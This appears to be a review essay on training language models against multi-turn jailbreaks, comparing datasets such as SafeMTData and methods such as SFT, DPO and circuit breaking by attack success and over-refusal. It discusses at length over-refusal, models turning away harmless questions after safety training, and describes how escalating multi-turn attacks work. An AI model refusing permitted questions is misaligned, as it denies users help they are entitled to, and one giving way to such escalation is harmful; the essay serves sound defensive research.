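# How Training on Multi-Turn Jailbreak Dialogues Affects Helpfulness and Single-Turn Safety

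## Attack dialogues as training data, and how side effects are measured

Developers train large language models to refuse certain requests, such as for help with building a weapon. A jailbreak is a way of getting the harmful answer anyway. In a multi-turn jailbreak, the user starts with harmless questions and moves step by step towards something the model would refuse if it came in the first message. The obvious remedy is to generate many of these conversations, called attack dialogues, write a refusal into each, and train the model further on them. This further training is called multi-turn safety fine-tuning.

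Training on attack dialogues makes the attacks it targets succeed less often, but researchers disagree about how much it harms performance on the other tasks that people mostly use the model for. The model may refuse an ordinary question about medicine or history, or get a sum wrong that it used to get right. Much of the disagreement comes from details of the training data and the tests.

### Why single-turn safety training leaves gaps

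Ordinary safety training is single-turn, meaning the developer shows the model one harmful message and the refusal it should give. Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *X-Teaming*, note that most safety datasets, test suites and classifiers are also single-turn. An attack dialogue may contain no message that resembles those examples, because the harm lies in the combined answers. Ren, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs know their vulnerabilities*, ran Llama Guard 2, a classifier that flags unsafe text, on the messages of their own multi-turn attack. The classifier rated them much less likely to be unsafe than the same harmful requests stated openly.

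*X-Boundary* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that, before any multi-turn training, two chat models that refused most plainly worded harmful requests gave harmful answers in most multi-turn attack attempts. Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with 11.67% of the plain requests but gave a harmful answer in 58.5% of attempts under ActorAttack, the multi-turn attack of Ren and colleagues. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B-Chat went from 15.83% to 71.5%. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 already complied with 56.67% of the plain requests, so its rate had less room to rise and reached 70%.

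### What one training example looks like

In the training dialogues, the user's early messages are harmless, and the assistant answers them. A later message drew a harmful answer from the model under attack when the researchers generated the dialogue, and they replace that answer with a refusal.

Ren and colleagues use a judge model, a language model that grades answers for harm, to find the first harmful answer in a dialogue, and they insert the refusal there. They do this rather than wait for the user's final request because answers in the middle of the dialogue can already help an attacker. Rahman and colleagues also replaced harmful answers with refusals when they built XGuard-Train, a set of 30,000 attack dialogues.

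A refusal placed one turn too late comes after the harmful content, and placing it a turn too early teaches the model to turn down a harmless question. In the data of Ren and colleagues, the refusal's position depends not only on the user's message but also on how one model, deepseek-chat from the Chinese company DeepSeek, answered that message and how the judge graded the answer. A more careful model might have answered the same message without harm, and training on the example would teach that model to refuse instead.

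### SafeMTData

This procedure produced SafeMTData, a training set that several later studies reuse. Ren and colleagues took 600 harmful instructions from the training data of an earlier defence, circuit breaking, after filtering out overlap with HarmBench, which they planned to use for testing. WizardLM-2-8x22B played the attacker, and Deepseek-chat played the assistant and later wrote the refusals. The team aimed for three successful dialogues per instruction, so that the set would include different routes to the same harmful end. Rahman and colleagues report an average dialogue length of 5.08 turns, compared with 5.10 in their own XGuard-Train.

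Sources give two sizes for the public set. Lu and colleagues, who trained on it, report 1,680 dialogues, and Ren and colleagues use the same number to label the larger of their two training runs. But the appendix of Ren and colleagues' paper also mentions collecting 1,000 successful dialogues. This number is probably left over from an earlier version of the paper, which labels the larger run 1,000 and gives identical scores for that run wherever both versions report them. The figure of 1,680 is safe to use for the public set, and it fits the collection procedure, which could yield at most 1,800 dialogues (three for each of 600 instructions). It is unclear from the text whether the model behind the published scores trained on 1,000 dialogues or 1,680.

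For each attack dialogue in the training data, Ren and colleagues added two conversations from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary helpful exchanges, to preserve general usefulness. The full set of attack dialogues therefore requires about 3,360 ordinary conversations.

Every dialogue in SafeMTData is built to contain a refusal. The set has no dialogues in which a user with harmless intent discusses a grim subject for five turns and gets help throughout. A model could fit this data by learning to recognise harm as it builds up, or by learning that long conversations on dangerous subjects end in refusal. Training on the attack dialogues alone rewards both equally.

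### Four training methods

Lu and colleagues applied four methods to data built from SafeMTData, and most of the later results refer to them by name.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives the model the conversation up to the chosen point, with the refusal as the target answer. Training raises the probability that the model assigns to each successive word of that refusal. SFT does not use the harmful answer that the model is supposed to avoid.

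Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same conversation. Here, the preferred answer is a refusal and the rejected one is a harmful reply. Training raises the probability of the refusal relative to the harmful reply, compared with the model's starting version. Lu and colleagues obtained the harmful replies by giving SafeMTData's questions to deepseek-chat and keeping the replies that a classifier marked as harmful.

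Gradient ascent reverses the usual direction of training, making the harmful answers less probable. It does not teach the model what to answer instead, so Lu and colleagues combined it with ordinary instruction data and refusals in a 5:5:1 ratio.

Circuit breaking works on the model's internal representations, the long lists of numbers that its layers compute from a text. Write h(x) for the representation of a text x in the model under training, and h₀(x) for the representation of the same text in a frozen copy of the original. Training then minimises a weighted sum of two terms:

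- for harmful texts, the average of max(0, cos(h(x), h₀(x)));
- for texts whose handling should stay the same, the average distance ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖.

The cosine is 1 when two representations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so the first term pushes the representation of harmful content away from its original direction until the two are at right angles. The second term keeps the representations of all other content where they were. Lu and colleagues start with most of the weight on the harmful texts and shift it to the others as training goes on.

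Training setups that share a name can differ considerably. Ren and colleagues ran SFT on SafeMTData for three passes through the data at a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) of 0.0002. Lu and colleagues made one pass at 0.0005, and Rahman and colleagues made three at 0.0001.

The baselines also differ, which matters more. Ren, Lu and their colleagues compare a finished chat model before and after the training, so their figures combine the effects of the attack dialogues and the ordinary conversations mixed in. Rahman and colleagues train one copy of a model on Tulu-Mix, another collection of general instruction data, and a second copy on Tulu-Mix plus attack dialogues. The difference between those two copies is a better measure of the attack dialogues' own effect.

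### Attack success rate and over-refusal rate

Two percentages recur throughout this literature:

ASR = 100 × (attack attempts that obtain a harmful answer) ÷ (all attack attempts)

over-refusal rate = 100 × (harmless prompts that the model refuses) ÷ (all harmless prompts)

Lower is better for both attack success rate (ASR) and over-refusal rate, but neither means much without the other. A model that refused every message would have an ASR of 0% and an over-refusal rate of 100%. Lu and colleagues note that when a real model's over-refusal rate is very high, a low ASR may only reflect indiscriminate rejection.

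ASR also depends on who or what judges the answers harmful. Ren and colleagues had GPT-4o grade answers from 1 to 5, counted only a 5 as a success, and checked the results against the majority vote of ten people per item. For the same set of answers from attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the success rate was 80% by human vote, 74% with GPT-4o, 58% with Llama Guard 2, and 100% with OpenAI's moderation service. Such differences help explain why the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct has an ASR of 78% under ActorAttack in the paper by Ren and colleagues but 58.5% in the one by Lu and colleagues, who used a different judge and a fixed set of attack questions. It is therefore much safer to compare ASRs within one paper than between papers.

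ActorAttack, later renamed ActorBreaker, generated the dialogues in SafeMTData, so a model trained on that set has already been exposed to the same kind of attack. Crescendo, RedQueen and X-Teaming are multi-turn attacks from other sources, which makes them better tests of whether the model's resistance is general.

### What the tests contain

| Test | One item | Score |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | Hand-written harmless question that superficially resembles a harmful one | Share refused |
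| OKTest | Hand-written harmless question from a realistic setting | Share refused |
| OR-Bench | Machine-written harmless question on a sensitive subject | Share refused |
| PHTest | Machine-written question that looks suspicious but is legitimate | Share refused |
| HarmBench | One of 510 harmful behaviours, requested plainly or through an attack | Share of harmful answers |
| WildGuard | Harmful request, either plain or disguised | Share of harmful answers |
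| MMLU | Knowledge question from one of many academic subjects | Share correct |
| GSM8K | Mathematical word problem that takes several steps | Share correct |
| HumanEval | Short programming task | Share of working solutions |
| MT-Bench | Open question with one follow-up | Grade out of 10 from a judge model |
| AlpacaEval | Open instruction | How often a judge model prefers the answer to a reference answer |

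XSTest is the oldest of the four over-refusal tests in the studies by Lu and colleagues. Röttger and colleagues introduced it in *XSTest* (2023) and found that several leading models of the time refused safe requests. They attributed this to lexical overfitting, meaning that the models reacted too strongly to particular words. For example, a question about how to blow up a balloon is safe but contains the words "blow up". One version of Llama 2 gave a response that described this question as meaningless and did not answer it.

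Developers who want to reduce over-refusal often train on harmless questions written by a language model rather than by people. These questions resemble those in OR-Bench and PHTest more than those in XSTest and OKTest, so an improvement on only OR-Bench and PHTest may not extend to other kinds of harmless questions.

Two papers report XSTest results that should not be compared directly. Lu and colleagues give the share of harmless prompts refused. Rahman and colleagues list XSTest among their single-turn safety tests and give 100 minus "refusal accuracy" under a heading for attack success.

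All four over-refusal tests consist of single questions, each posed in a new conversation. Among the ability tests, only MT-Bench has a second turn, and it covers everyday subjects such as writing and reasoning. So although the usual tests use long conversations to measure multi-turn safety, they measure the side effects of multi-turn training almost entirely with single questions.

### One question in three positions

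A user writing about a historical poisoning might ask how investigators detected it. The answer is history with some old forensic chemistry.

A tester can ask this question on its own in a new conversation. It is then a borderline-harmless question like those in XSTest, and refusing it is over-refusal in the standard sense. The word "poisoning" would probably trigger the refusal.

The tester can also ask the same question, word for word, as the fifth turn, after the model has answered four questions about the victim, the household, the doctors and the trial. The conversation then has the length and outline of an average attack dialogue in SafeMTData. If the model answers the question when it is asked alone but refuses it here, the earlier turns must have caused the refusal. This version tests whether training has made the model refuse honest users in long conversations about sensitive subjects.

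The harmless question can also follow a refusal. Suppose the user asks for the exact dose and the model declines. The user accepts that and asks how investigators detected the poison. This tests whether a model that has refused once will also refuse harmless questions later in the conversation.

To isolate the effect of training, the tester would ask the model the question in each position before and after fine-tuning. In a hypothetical example, refusals across many such questions might rise from 5% to 10% when the question stands alone and from 5% to 40% when it comes fifth. Single-question tests such as XSTest, OKTest, OR-Bench and PHTest would record only the 5-percentage-point rise, so their scores could not rule out the larger one.

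The later positions are harder to score, which may be one reason the standard tests leave them out. The question is harmless on its own, but after a request for a way to poison someone without being caught, it could be a request for the mistakes to avoid, and a refusal might be right. A test of harmless follow-ups therefore needs people to judge whole conversations, including what the user asked for before the model refused.

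## The view that this training makes models refuse too much

Some researchers argue that multi-turn safety fine-tuning lowers attack success rates largely by making a model refuse more prompts of every kind, including harmless ones. Lu and colleagues made the most detailed case for this view in February 2025. When they ran SFT on SafeMTData with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the attack success rate under ActorAttack fell from 58.5% to 19.5%, but the model's refusals of harmless prompts rose from 6.8% to 27.2% on XSTest (from 17 to 68 of 250 prompts) and from 13.67% to 57.33% on PHTest.

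Ordinary people ask questions like the examples Lu and colleagues give, which include one about the harmful effects of meth on the body and one about whether there is an effective programme for teaching children about the dangers of molestation. Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused questions of this sort after training with the existing methods. Such refusals deny parents and teachers useful answers without stopping any attacker.

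### The pattern across methods and models

The same team ran SFT, DPO, gradient ascent and circuit breaking on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and two other chat models of similar size. They then ran all but gradient ascent on the larger Qwen2.5-14B-Chat and on two reasoning models, which write a long chain of reasoning before they answer.

For SFT and DPO, they mixed in two ordinary conversations for every attack dialogue, as Ren and colleagues had done. For circuit breaking, they added harmful answers from the attack dialogues to an existing set of single-turn examples. The circuit-breaking results therefore reflect both kinds of data, although according to a separate comparison, much of the rise in over-refusal comes from the attack dialogues.

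Each cell below shows the ASR under ActorAttack, then the average over-refusal rate across XSTest, OKTest, OR-Bench and PHTest, both as percentages.

| Model | Original | SFT | DPO | Gradient ascent | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58.5 / 9.4 | 19.5 / 37.2 | 17.5 / 26.7 | 38.5 / 18.6 | 16.5 / 34.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Chat | 76.0 / 8.2 | 21.0 / 46.7 | 38.0 / 22.8 | 38.0 / 70.4 | 15.5 / 31.1 |
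| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 70.0 / 12.1 | 37.5 / 45.9 | 44.5 / 30.5 | 24.0 / 49.0 | 15.0 / 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Chat | 71.5 / 4.8 | 52.0 / 47.2 | 54.5 / 7.9 | – | 23.5 / 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 83.5 / 1.9 | 44.5 / 47.7 | 67.0 / 2.7 | – | 77.5 / 4.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 79.0 / 1.9 | 59.5 / 10.1 | 74.0 / 4.2 | – | 54.0 / 6.0 |

All 21 training runs made ActorAttack less successful and raised the average over-refusal rate. For the four chat models, refusals rose on all four tests under every method, in 60 comparisons out of 60, so chance can't explain the direction of the effect. The size of the effect varied widely, with the average rising by about 3 percentage points after DPO on Qwen2.5-14B-Chat and by 62 after gradient ascent on Qwen2.5-7B-Chat.

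Circuit breaking gave the best protection against ActorAttack on all four chat models, but it also raised their average over-refusal by 23 to 43 points. A developer who chose a method by attack success rate alone would pick it for all four.

The paper's text overstates the over-refusal caused by gradient ascent. According to the text, over-refusal after gradient ascent is above 50% on all four tests, but in the tables this is true only of Qwen2.5-7B-Chat. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gradient ascent caused the least over-refusal of the four methods, with 10.8% on XSTest. The text also puts that model's PHTest refusals above 40% for every method, but the table gives 35.33% for gradient ascent. These corrections don't weaken the argument, because the method that caused the least over-refusal on Llama-3-8B-Instruct was also the least effective against ActorAttack.

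Gradient ascent on Qwen2.5-7B-Chat gave a result that is strange in the opposite way. The model refused 85.33% of PHTest's harmless prompts, yet ActorAttack still succeeded 38% of the time. Lu and colleagues searched over several training settings for gradient ascent on this model only, which makes poor tuning a less likely explanation.

The largest rise in refusals on XSTest was in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by training a Llama model on text from its larger reasoning model, R1. It refused 1 of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts (0.4%) before any safety fine-tuning and 146 (58.4%) after SFT. ActorAttack still got a harmful answer in 44.5% of attempts, so the model would have been much less useful to users while remaining easy to attack.

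The same training data and objective had a much smaller effect on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the other reasoning model. Its XSTest refusals rose from 1.6% to 7.6%, and the attack success rate under ActorAttack fell from 79% to 59.5%. The size of the increase in refusals therefore depends heavily on the starting model.

### What a low attack success rate is worth

Lu and colleagues argue that over-refusal, besides being an unwelcome side effect, makes the attack success rate (ASR) unreliable. A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero, the best possible score, even though it has learned nothing about harm.

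Real models fall short of that limit, but extra refusals lower their ASR in the same way. If a developer made a model with an ASR of 60% refuse half of all messages at random, and each attack depended on a single answer, the ASR would drop to 30%, but the model would be no better at recognising harmful requests.

Multi-turn attacks make the problem worse, because the model gets several chances to refuse. If an attack needs five answers and the model refuses each message 30% of the time, it gives all five answers only 17% of the time. A modest amount of blind refusal could therefore look like strong multi-turn safety.

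One rough check is to take the share of ActorAttack attempts that fail and subtract the average over-refusal rate. If each attack depends on one answer, adding random refusals to a model shrinks this gap towards zero. For the original Qwen2.5-14B-Chat the gap is 24 points. After SFT, 48% of attacks fail and the model refuses 47% of harmless questions, so the gap has almost vanished. Gradient ascent on Qwen2.5-7B-Chat takes it from 16 points to minus 8, meaning that the model turns away harmless questions more often than it withstands attacks. The gap also shrinks after SFT on the Llama reasoning model, from 15 points to 8, and it hardly moves after SFT on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. For these four runs the charge of indiscriminate refusal looks fair, at least where ActorAttack is concerned. (SFT on the 14B model did much better against RedQueen, whose ASR fell from 63.5% to 10%.)

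The gap grew in most of the other runs. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct it went from 32 points to 43 after SFT, 49 after circuit breaking and 56 after DPO. These models may well have learned to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but a model with several chances to refuse can also widen the gap by refusing blindly, for the reason given above. Refusal rates in long harmless conversations would help to distinguish these explanations, but the over-refusal tests include no such conversations. The argument of Lu and colleagues is therefore a reason to doubt these ASRs, but it does not establish how much of the improvement is real.

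The ambiguity is visible in individual conversations. *TRACE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a different way of training against multi-turn attacks, includes one in which the user asks about flirting for a few turns and then asks for seductive lines for an intimate conversation. The model refuses, and the judge records a failed attack. The last request is harmless if it comes from an adult with no further aim, and a tester could equally record the refusal as over-refusal. It counts as a successful defence only because the benchmark started from a request for sexual content that the user never typed.

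Judges also sometimes mistake a safe reply for a successful attack. In another conversation that Li and colleagues print, the model offers to help with a firm letter about personal belongings but declines to include threats, and the judge marks the attack as successful. Errors like this raise the ASR, so the published figures can be too high as well as too low.

### Refusals during training

Comparing finished models mixes the effects of data, settings and length of training, which differ between methods. Lu and colleagues also tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct every 100 steps during training. The ASR under multi-turn attack fell steadily as training went on, and the over-refusal rate rose. Because only the amount of training changed, this is better evidence for a trade-off than the differences between methods. A developer who stops training early keeps more of the model's helpfulness, but more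 attacks succeed.

The curve is coarse, though, because the circuit-breaking run on this model lasted 180 steps, which leaves room for only one or two measurements. And even if the two rates move together, one need not cause the other. Training could be making the model refuse more in general, which would increase both safety and over-refusal. This distinction matters mainly to someone looking for a better method, because a different method can sometimes produce one of two joint effects without the other.

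Li and colleagues found a similar pattern on a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B. They trained it on 400 harmful requests, each with a safe answer and a harmful one. The data included no attack dialogues, so the experiment can't show what effect such dialogues have, only how refusals of harmless prompts changed as multi-turn ASR fell. Averaged over seven multi-turn attacks, ASR fell from 60% to 27%, while refusals of XSTest's harmless prompts rose from 5.48% to 17.23%. With a different strength for the part of the training that limits changes to the model, the model regained some of the lost helpfulness, refusing 12.15% of the harmless prompts, but ASR was slightly higher, at 31%.

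Li and colleagues also tested W-DOOR, a version of an older method from *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) that trains refusal and the suppression of harmful answers as separate goals. Run on the same 400 requests, W-DOOR raised XSTest refusals to 11.75%, about twice the original rate, but did not reduce this model's average multi-turn ASR, which stayed at 59%. The newer method had practically the same over-refusal rate but roughly halved the ASR, leaving it 28 points lower than W-DOOR did.

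I read these results as showing that each method has its own trade-off curve.

### DPO on the 14B model

One result in the table seems to count against the whole view. After DPO, Qwen2.5-14B-Chat refused 6.4% of XSTest's harmless prompts, up from 4%, and 8.67% of PHTest's, up from 4%. After SFT, the same model refused 43.6% and 62.67%. If training on attack dialogues can increase refusals as little as DPO did here, over-refusal would seem to be a fault of SFT and circuit breaking.

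However, DPO did little to stop the attacks. ActorAttack's success rate fell from 71.5% to 54.5%, RedQueen's from 63.5% to 45%, and Crescendo's from 36% to 32%. Every Crescendo rate in the study is an even number, which suggests 50 attempts per model, in which case Crescendo succeeded only two fewer times.

The method may be at fault. Zhao and colleagues argue that DPO's training objective is poorly suited to teaching refusal. The objective rewards widening the gap between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, and Li and colleagues point out that this gap can widen when the model becomes less likely to produce just one word of the harmful answer. The rest of that answer may remain as likely as before. The settings could also be at fault. Lu and colleagues adjusted circuit breaking for the 14B model and ran it for twice as many steps, but they list a single set of DPO settings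 for all models, with a learning rate one-fiftieth of the SFT rate.

On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, however, DPO gave better protection against ActorAttack than SFT did, with an ASR of 17.5% compared with 19.5%, and caused less over-refusal. Across the six models, DPO added little over-refusal only where it also gave little protection. On the 14B model and the two reasoning models, it lowered the ASR under ActorAttack by 17 points or less and raised average over-refusal by about 3 points at most. On the three smaller chat models, it lowered the ASR by 25 to 41 points and raised average over-refusal by 15 to 18 points. This fits a trade-off between protection and over-refusal quite well, with the 14B model near the start of the curve.

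SFT on the 14B model fits less well. It left ActorAttack's success rate at 52%, almost the same as DPO, and caused about six times as much over-refusal. Its much better results against RedQueen and Crescendo account for some of the difference, but it is hard to believe that those results required refusing nearly half of the harmless test questions. The table may also contain an error, because SFT and circuit breaking have identical refusal rates for this model on both XSTest (43.6%) and OKTest (51.33%), which would be a remarkable coincidence for two such different methods.

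DPO's result on the 14B model is therefore weak evidence for either side. A useful experiment would continue DPO until ActorAttack's success rate reached the 23.5% that circuit breaking achieved, and then measure over-refusal. A rate below 10% would be strong evidence against the trade-off. Lu and colleagues report no such experiment.

The DPO result for the Llama reasoning model is harder to reconcile with this view. DPO reduced the share of plainly worded harmful requests that the model complied with from 55.42% to 17.5%, nearly as low as after SFT, while XSTest refusals stayed at 0.4%. But ActorAttack still succeeded 67% of the time, so the improvement did not extend to the attacks that the training was meant to stop.

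### What the holders of this view conclude

Lu and colleagues still do not reject attack dialogues as training data. They blame existing methods for failing to separate harmful from harmless content on the same subjects, and think a better method can repair most of the damage. Their method, X-Boundary, matched circuit breaking's 16.5% under ActorAttack on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with an XSTest refusal rate of 8.4%. The November 2025 version of their paper keeps this conclusion and reports a reduction in over-refusal of about 20%.

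X-Boundary's comparison also calls for some caution because the paper proposes its own remedy, and weak results for existing methods make a new one look better. X-Boundary's training data included harmless questions on sensitive subjects, and the team tuned how many to use for each model. The SFT and DPO runs used general conversations, such as UltraChat, to preserve helpfulness. A developer who noticed that SFT was causing refusals of harmless drug questions would probably start by adding such questions to the training data, but the main comparison does not include SFT or DPO with that change.

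Ren and colleagues, who created SafeMTData, provide only limited support for this view. They acknowledge a trade-off between helpfulness and safety after fine-tuning on their data, and they suggest that reinforcement learning with a separate score for each turn might improve it. However, they measured helpfulness with tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and chat quality, and did not test for over-refusal. The two teams also overlap, since Lu co-wrote both papers. The large increases in refusals after training on SafeMTData therefore come from one group's experiments, mostly on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

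## The view that the costs are small with suitable data and objectives

Several teams have trained models on attack dialogues and reported almost no loss of helpfulness. If their results hold up, the over-refusal that Lu and colleagues measured comes from particular training data and objectives, and developers can avoid most of it by choosing others. The evidence comes from a large DPO experiment from 2024, a 2025 method that rewards both helpfulness and safety, and newer training sets that correct the model's answers in the middle of a conversation as well as at the end.

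### Red Queen Guard

In *Red Queen*, Jiang, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) built a training set, Red Queen Guard, to defend against their own attack, in which the user claims to be trying to stop someone else's crime. They took 20 successful attack dialogues for each combination of 40 scenarios and 14 categories of harm, 11,200 in all, and turned each dialogue into a preference pair. The rejected answer was Llama-3.1-70B's harmful one. For the preferred answer, they told Llama-3.1-405B to decline, explain why the act is illegal and fit the reply to the user's stated job or relationship.

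They then ran DPO on three Llama 3.1 models. The table gives percentages before and after training; MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU.

| Model | ASR under RedQueen | MMLU-Pro | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8 → 1.2 | 48.3 → 48.3 | 27.8 → 26.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37.9 → 1.3 | 55.1 → 55.1 | 34.9 → 36.8 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 50.2 → 0.1 | 64.5 → 64.2 | 32.0 → 32.1 |

The attack almost stopped working, and the other scores barely changed. The largest loss, 1.8 points on AlpacaEval for the 8B model, is about the same size as the 70B model's gain, so both could be noise. The experiment also includes much larger models than Lu and colleagues used, since theirs had at most 14 billion parameters. The choice of data mattered too. When the team added HH-RLHF, an older preference dataset, the 70B model's attack success rate fell only to 26%.

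Jiang and colleagues report in their abstract an ASR below 1% after training, but only the 405B model reached that level. The 8B model's starting ASR matches the one they report elsewhere for the older Llama-3-8B, so the 8B row may compare two different models. More importantly, the 5,539 test dialogues come from the same 40 scenarios as the training data, although no dialogue appears in both. The results therefore show that the models learned to resist these scenarios, but provide little evidence about other attacks.

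### Scoring an answer by how the conversation ends

In *MTSA*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) changed the training objective as well as the data. They argue that training only on the last turn generalises poorly because harm in these conversations builds up over several answers. Their method, Multi-Turn Safety Alignment (MTSA), evaluates an earlier answer by what happens later in the conversation.

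A second model, the red-team model, plays the attacker for up to five turns. At some point in the conversation, s, the target model has two possible answers, r and r′. The two models continue the conversation separately from each answer, and a reward model scores the two endings as R and R′. Training then minimises

( (1/η) × [ log(π_new(r|s) / π_old(r|s)) − log(π_new(r′|s) / π_old(r′|s)) ] − [R − R′] )²

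π_old and π_new are the probabilities that the target model gives an answer before and after the update, and η is a constant that sets how far the update may move the model. The first square bracket measures how much training has shifted the model towards r and away from r′. The second measures how much better the conversation ended after r than after r′. The loss is zero when the shift matches the difference between the endings.

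Suppose the endings score 0.8 and 0.3, and η is 1. The training target then multiplies the odds of r relative to r′ by e^0.5, or about 1.65. If the two endings score the same, the target leaves the odds unchanged. A helpful answer to an early question about a sensitive subject therefore becomes less likely relative to the alternative only if the conversations that follow it tend to end worse. DPO has no such limit and keeps increasing the odds of the preferred answer, even if it is only slightly better than the other.

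The scores are noisy because each is based on a few sampled continuations. A good answer can get a low score because the rest of the conversation happened to go badly.

Rewarding harmlessness alone would favour blanket refusal, so Guo and colleagues score both harmlessness and helpfulness with ArmoRM, a reward model that combines ratings of several qualities.

Each of the three training rounds includes 600 harmful goals for the attacker and 1,000 harmless prompts. The attacker and target models both learn between rounds, so the target keeps facing attacks that fit its current weaknesses.

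### What the MTSA tests found

Guo and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter chat models from 2023, Hugging Face's Zephyr-7B-beta and Meta's Llama-2-7B-chat. They claim in the introduction that three rounds of training made the models safer without reducing their general ability or causing over-rejection. The table shows scores before and after training.

| Measure | Zephyr-7B-beta | Llama-2-7B-chat |
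|---|---|---|
| ASR under MTSA's own attack (%) | 74.5 → 23.5 | 50.5 → 24.0 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 6.76 → 6.78 | 5.64 → 5.57 |
| AlpacaEval (%) | 78.35 → 77.45 | 71.39 → 70.21 |
| XSTest (%, lower is better) | 28.3 → 23.1 | 34.0 → 25.2 |

The claim about general ability is nearly right. AlpacaEval fell by about one point on each model, and MT-Bench hardly changed.

Some of the best support for this view comes from a comparison of MTSA with two earlier methods, HARM and MART. On Llama-2-7B-chat, HARM lowered the AlpacaEval score by 7.3 points and MART by 5.2, while MTSA lowered it by 1.2. MTSA also protected the model better, both against its own attacker and on CoSafe, a set of multi-turn attacks from another team. On CoSafe, the share of harmful answers fell from 39.4% to 15.4% with MTSA, 22.8% with MART and 24.5% with HARM. MTSA did better on both safety and usefulness, which would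 not be possible if there were a single fixed trade-off between them.

The protection extended to attacks the red-team model had not generated. On Zephyr, ActorAttack's success rate fell from 43.5% to 12.5%, and RedQueen's from 57.5% to 19.5%. Guo and colleagues treat both attacks as unfamiliar, although in one of the examples they used to prepare the red-team model, the user poses as a police officer, a role RedQueen also uses. Lu and colleagues saw a similar drop in ActorAttack's success rate after SFT of Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, but over-refusal rose sharply.

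One published conversation suggests how MTSA can lower the attack success rate with few refusals. The user asks the trained model four increasingly pointed questions about stealing personal data. The model answers the first two. For the last two, it says that it can't support such activity, then describes it in general terms. GPT-4o grades the four answers 1, 3, 2 and 3 for harm, and only a 5 counts as a successful attack. The model stays useful to someone with an honest interest in security, but a stricter judge might find some of these answers harmful.

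### Preference pairs in the middle of a conversation

Yan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *MUSE*, keep the DPO objective but change which turns it applies to. Their defence, MUSE-D, starts from a tree of simulated attacks in which each branch is a different next question. For each intermediate turn, they divide the number of successful attacks that passed through it by the number of times the search visited it. If the ratio is high, they have the model write a safer version of its answer at that turn, then train the model to prefer that version to the original. They also include pairs from the ends of successful attacks.

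This teaches the model to change course before the harmful request arrives, but the rejected answer may have been harmless. How often that happens depends on what ratio of successes to visits counts as high. Yan and colleagues give the cut-off as 5, which this ratio can never reach. They also use 5 as the cut-off on their judge's ten-point safety scale, so they may have confused the two.

On Qwen2.5-7B, MUSE-D reduced ActorAttack's success rate from 57% to 14.5%, while ordinary DPO reduced it to 38.5%. After MUSE-D training, knowledge scores on MMLU stayed within 0.2 points of the original on all three models tested. MT-Bench scores fell on all three, most of all on Llama-3-8B, from 7.14 to 6.71, and each was lower than the score after ordinary DPO. Yan and colleagues describe the declines across their ability tests as not statistically significant, but the consistent drop on MT-Bench suggests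 a small loss of chat quality.

*Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) criticises MUSE-D for pushing answers towards refusal when the user's question is only potentially dangerous. Its own method, TRACE, is unrelated to the method of the same name by Li and colleagues.

To find which earlier exchanges an attack depends on, they take a successful attack, delete one earlier exchange and have the model answer the final question again. If the new answer is harmless, the deleted exchange was necessary to the attack. About 47% of earlier exchanges were necessary, so the method leaves the rest out of the training data.

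A guard model then checks whether the answer in each necessary exchange was itself harmful. If it was, the preferred answer is a refusal with a short explanation and, where possible, a safe alternative. Otherwise, the preferred answer still helps with the question but leaves out details that would make later misuse easier and specifies which uses are legitimate. For example, a model trained this way should still describe how investigators detected a historical poisoning if a user asks.

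The final set has 4,777 pairs that teach refusal or redirection and 2,248 that teach limited help. Nearly a third of the examples show the model continuing to help in a conversation that later turned harmful, a kind of target answer that SafeMTData lacks.

He and colleagues compared several kinds of training on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. All figures are percentages, and GPQA is a test of graduate-level science questions.

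| Training | ASR, ActorAttack | ASR, He and colleagues' attack | GSM8K | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2 | 87.8 | 86.5 | 34.2 |
| SFT on SafeMTData and UltraChat | 3.1 | 28.3 | 81.0 | 32.6 |
| MUSE-D | 30.8 | 50.9 | 82.5 | 32.8 |
| TRACE, without the limited-help pairs | 17.6 | 10.1 | 83.5 | 32.0 |
| TRACE, full set | 15.7 | 9.4 | 84.5 | 35.6 |

SFT did best against ActorAttack, the source of its training data, but lowered the GSM8K score by 5.5 points, or about 73 of the test's 1,319 problems. Training on the full TRACE set lowered it by 2 points, or about 26 problems. Adding the limited-help pairs improved both ability scores without weakening the protection, which supports the view that the content of the preferred answers affects how much ability is lost. But the GPQA gain is weak evidence, because 3.6 points is only about 16 questions even on the 448-question main set.

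### The missing over-refusal tests

The main objection is that most of these studies did not measure over-refusal, the harm that Lu and colleagues found. Jiang and colleagues tested Red Queen Guard's side effects only with MMLU-Pro and AlpacaEval. A model could start refusing half of XSTest's harmless prompts and still score nearly the same on both benchmarks, because few of their questions resemble harmful requests. Li and colleagues treat over-refusal and lost ability as separate problems and measure them with separate tests. Red Queen Guard's results therefore can't contradict the finding that multi-turn safety training increases over-refusal.

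There are also reasons to suspect that over-refusal did increase. Lu and colleagues ran DPO at the same learning rate as Jiang and colleagues, though on different data, and over-refusal nearly tripled on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In Red Queen Guard's training pairs, a user who reports someone else's planned crime always gets a refusal. A parent who finds worrying messages on a child's phone and wants to know how seriously to take them would begin in much the same way, so the model might refuse them too.

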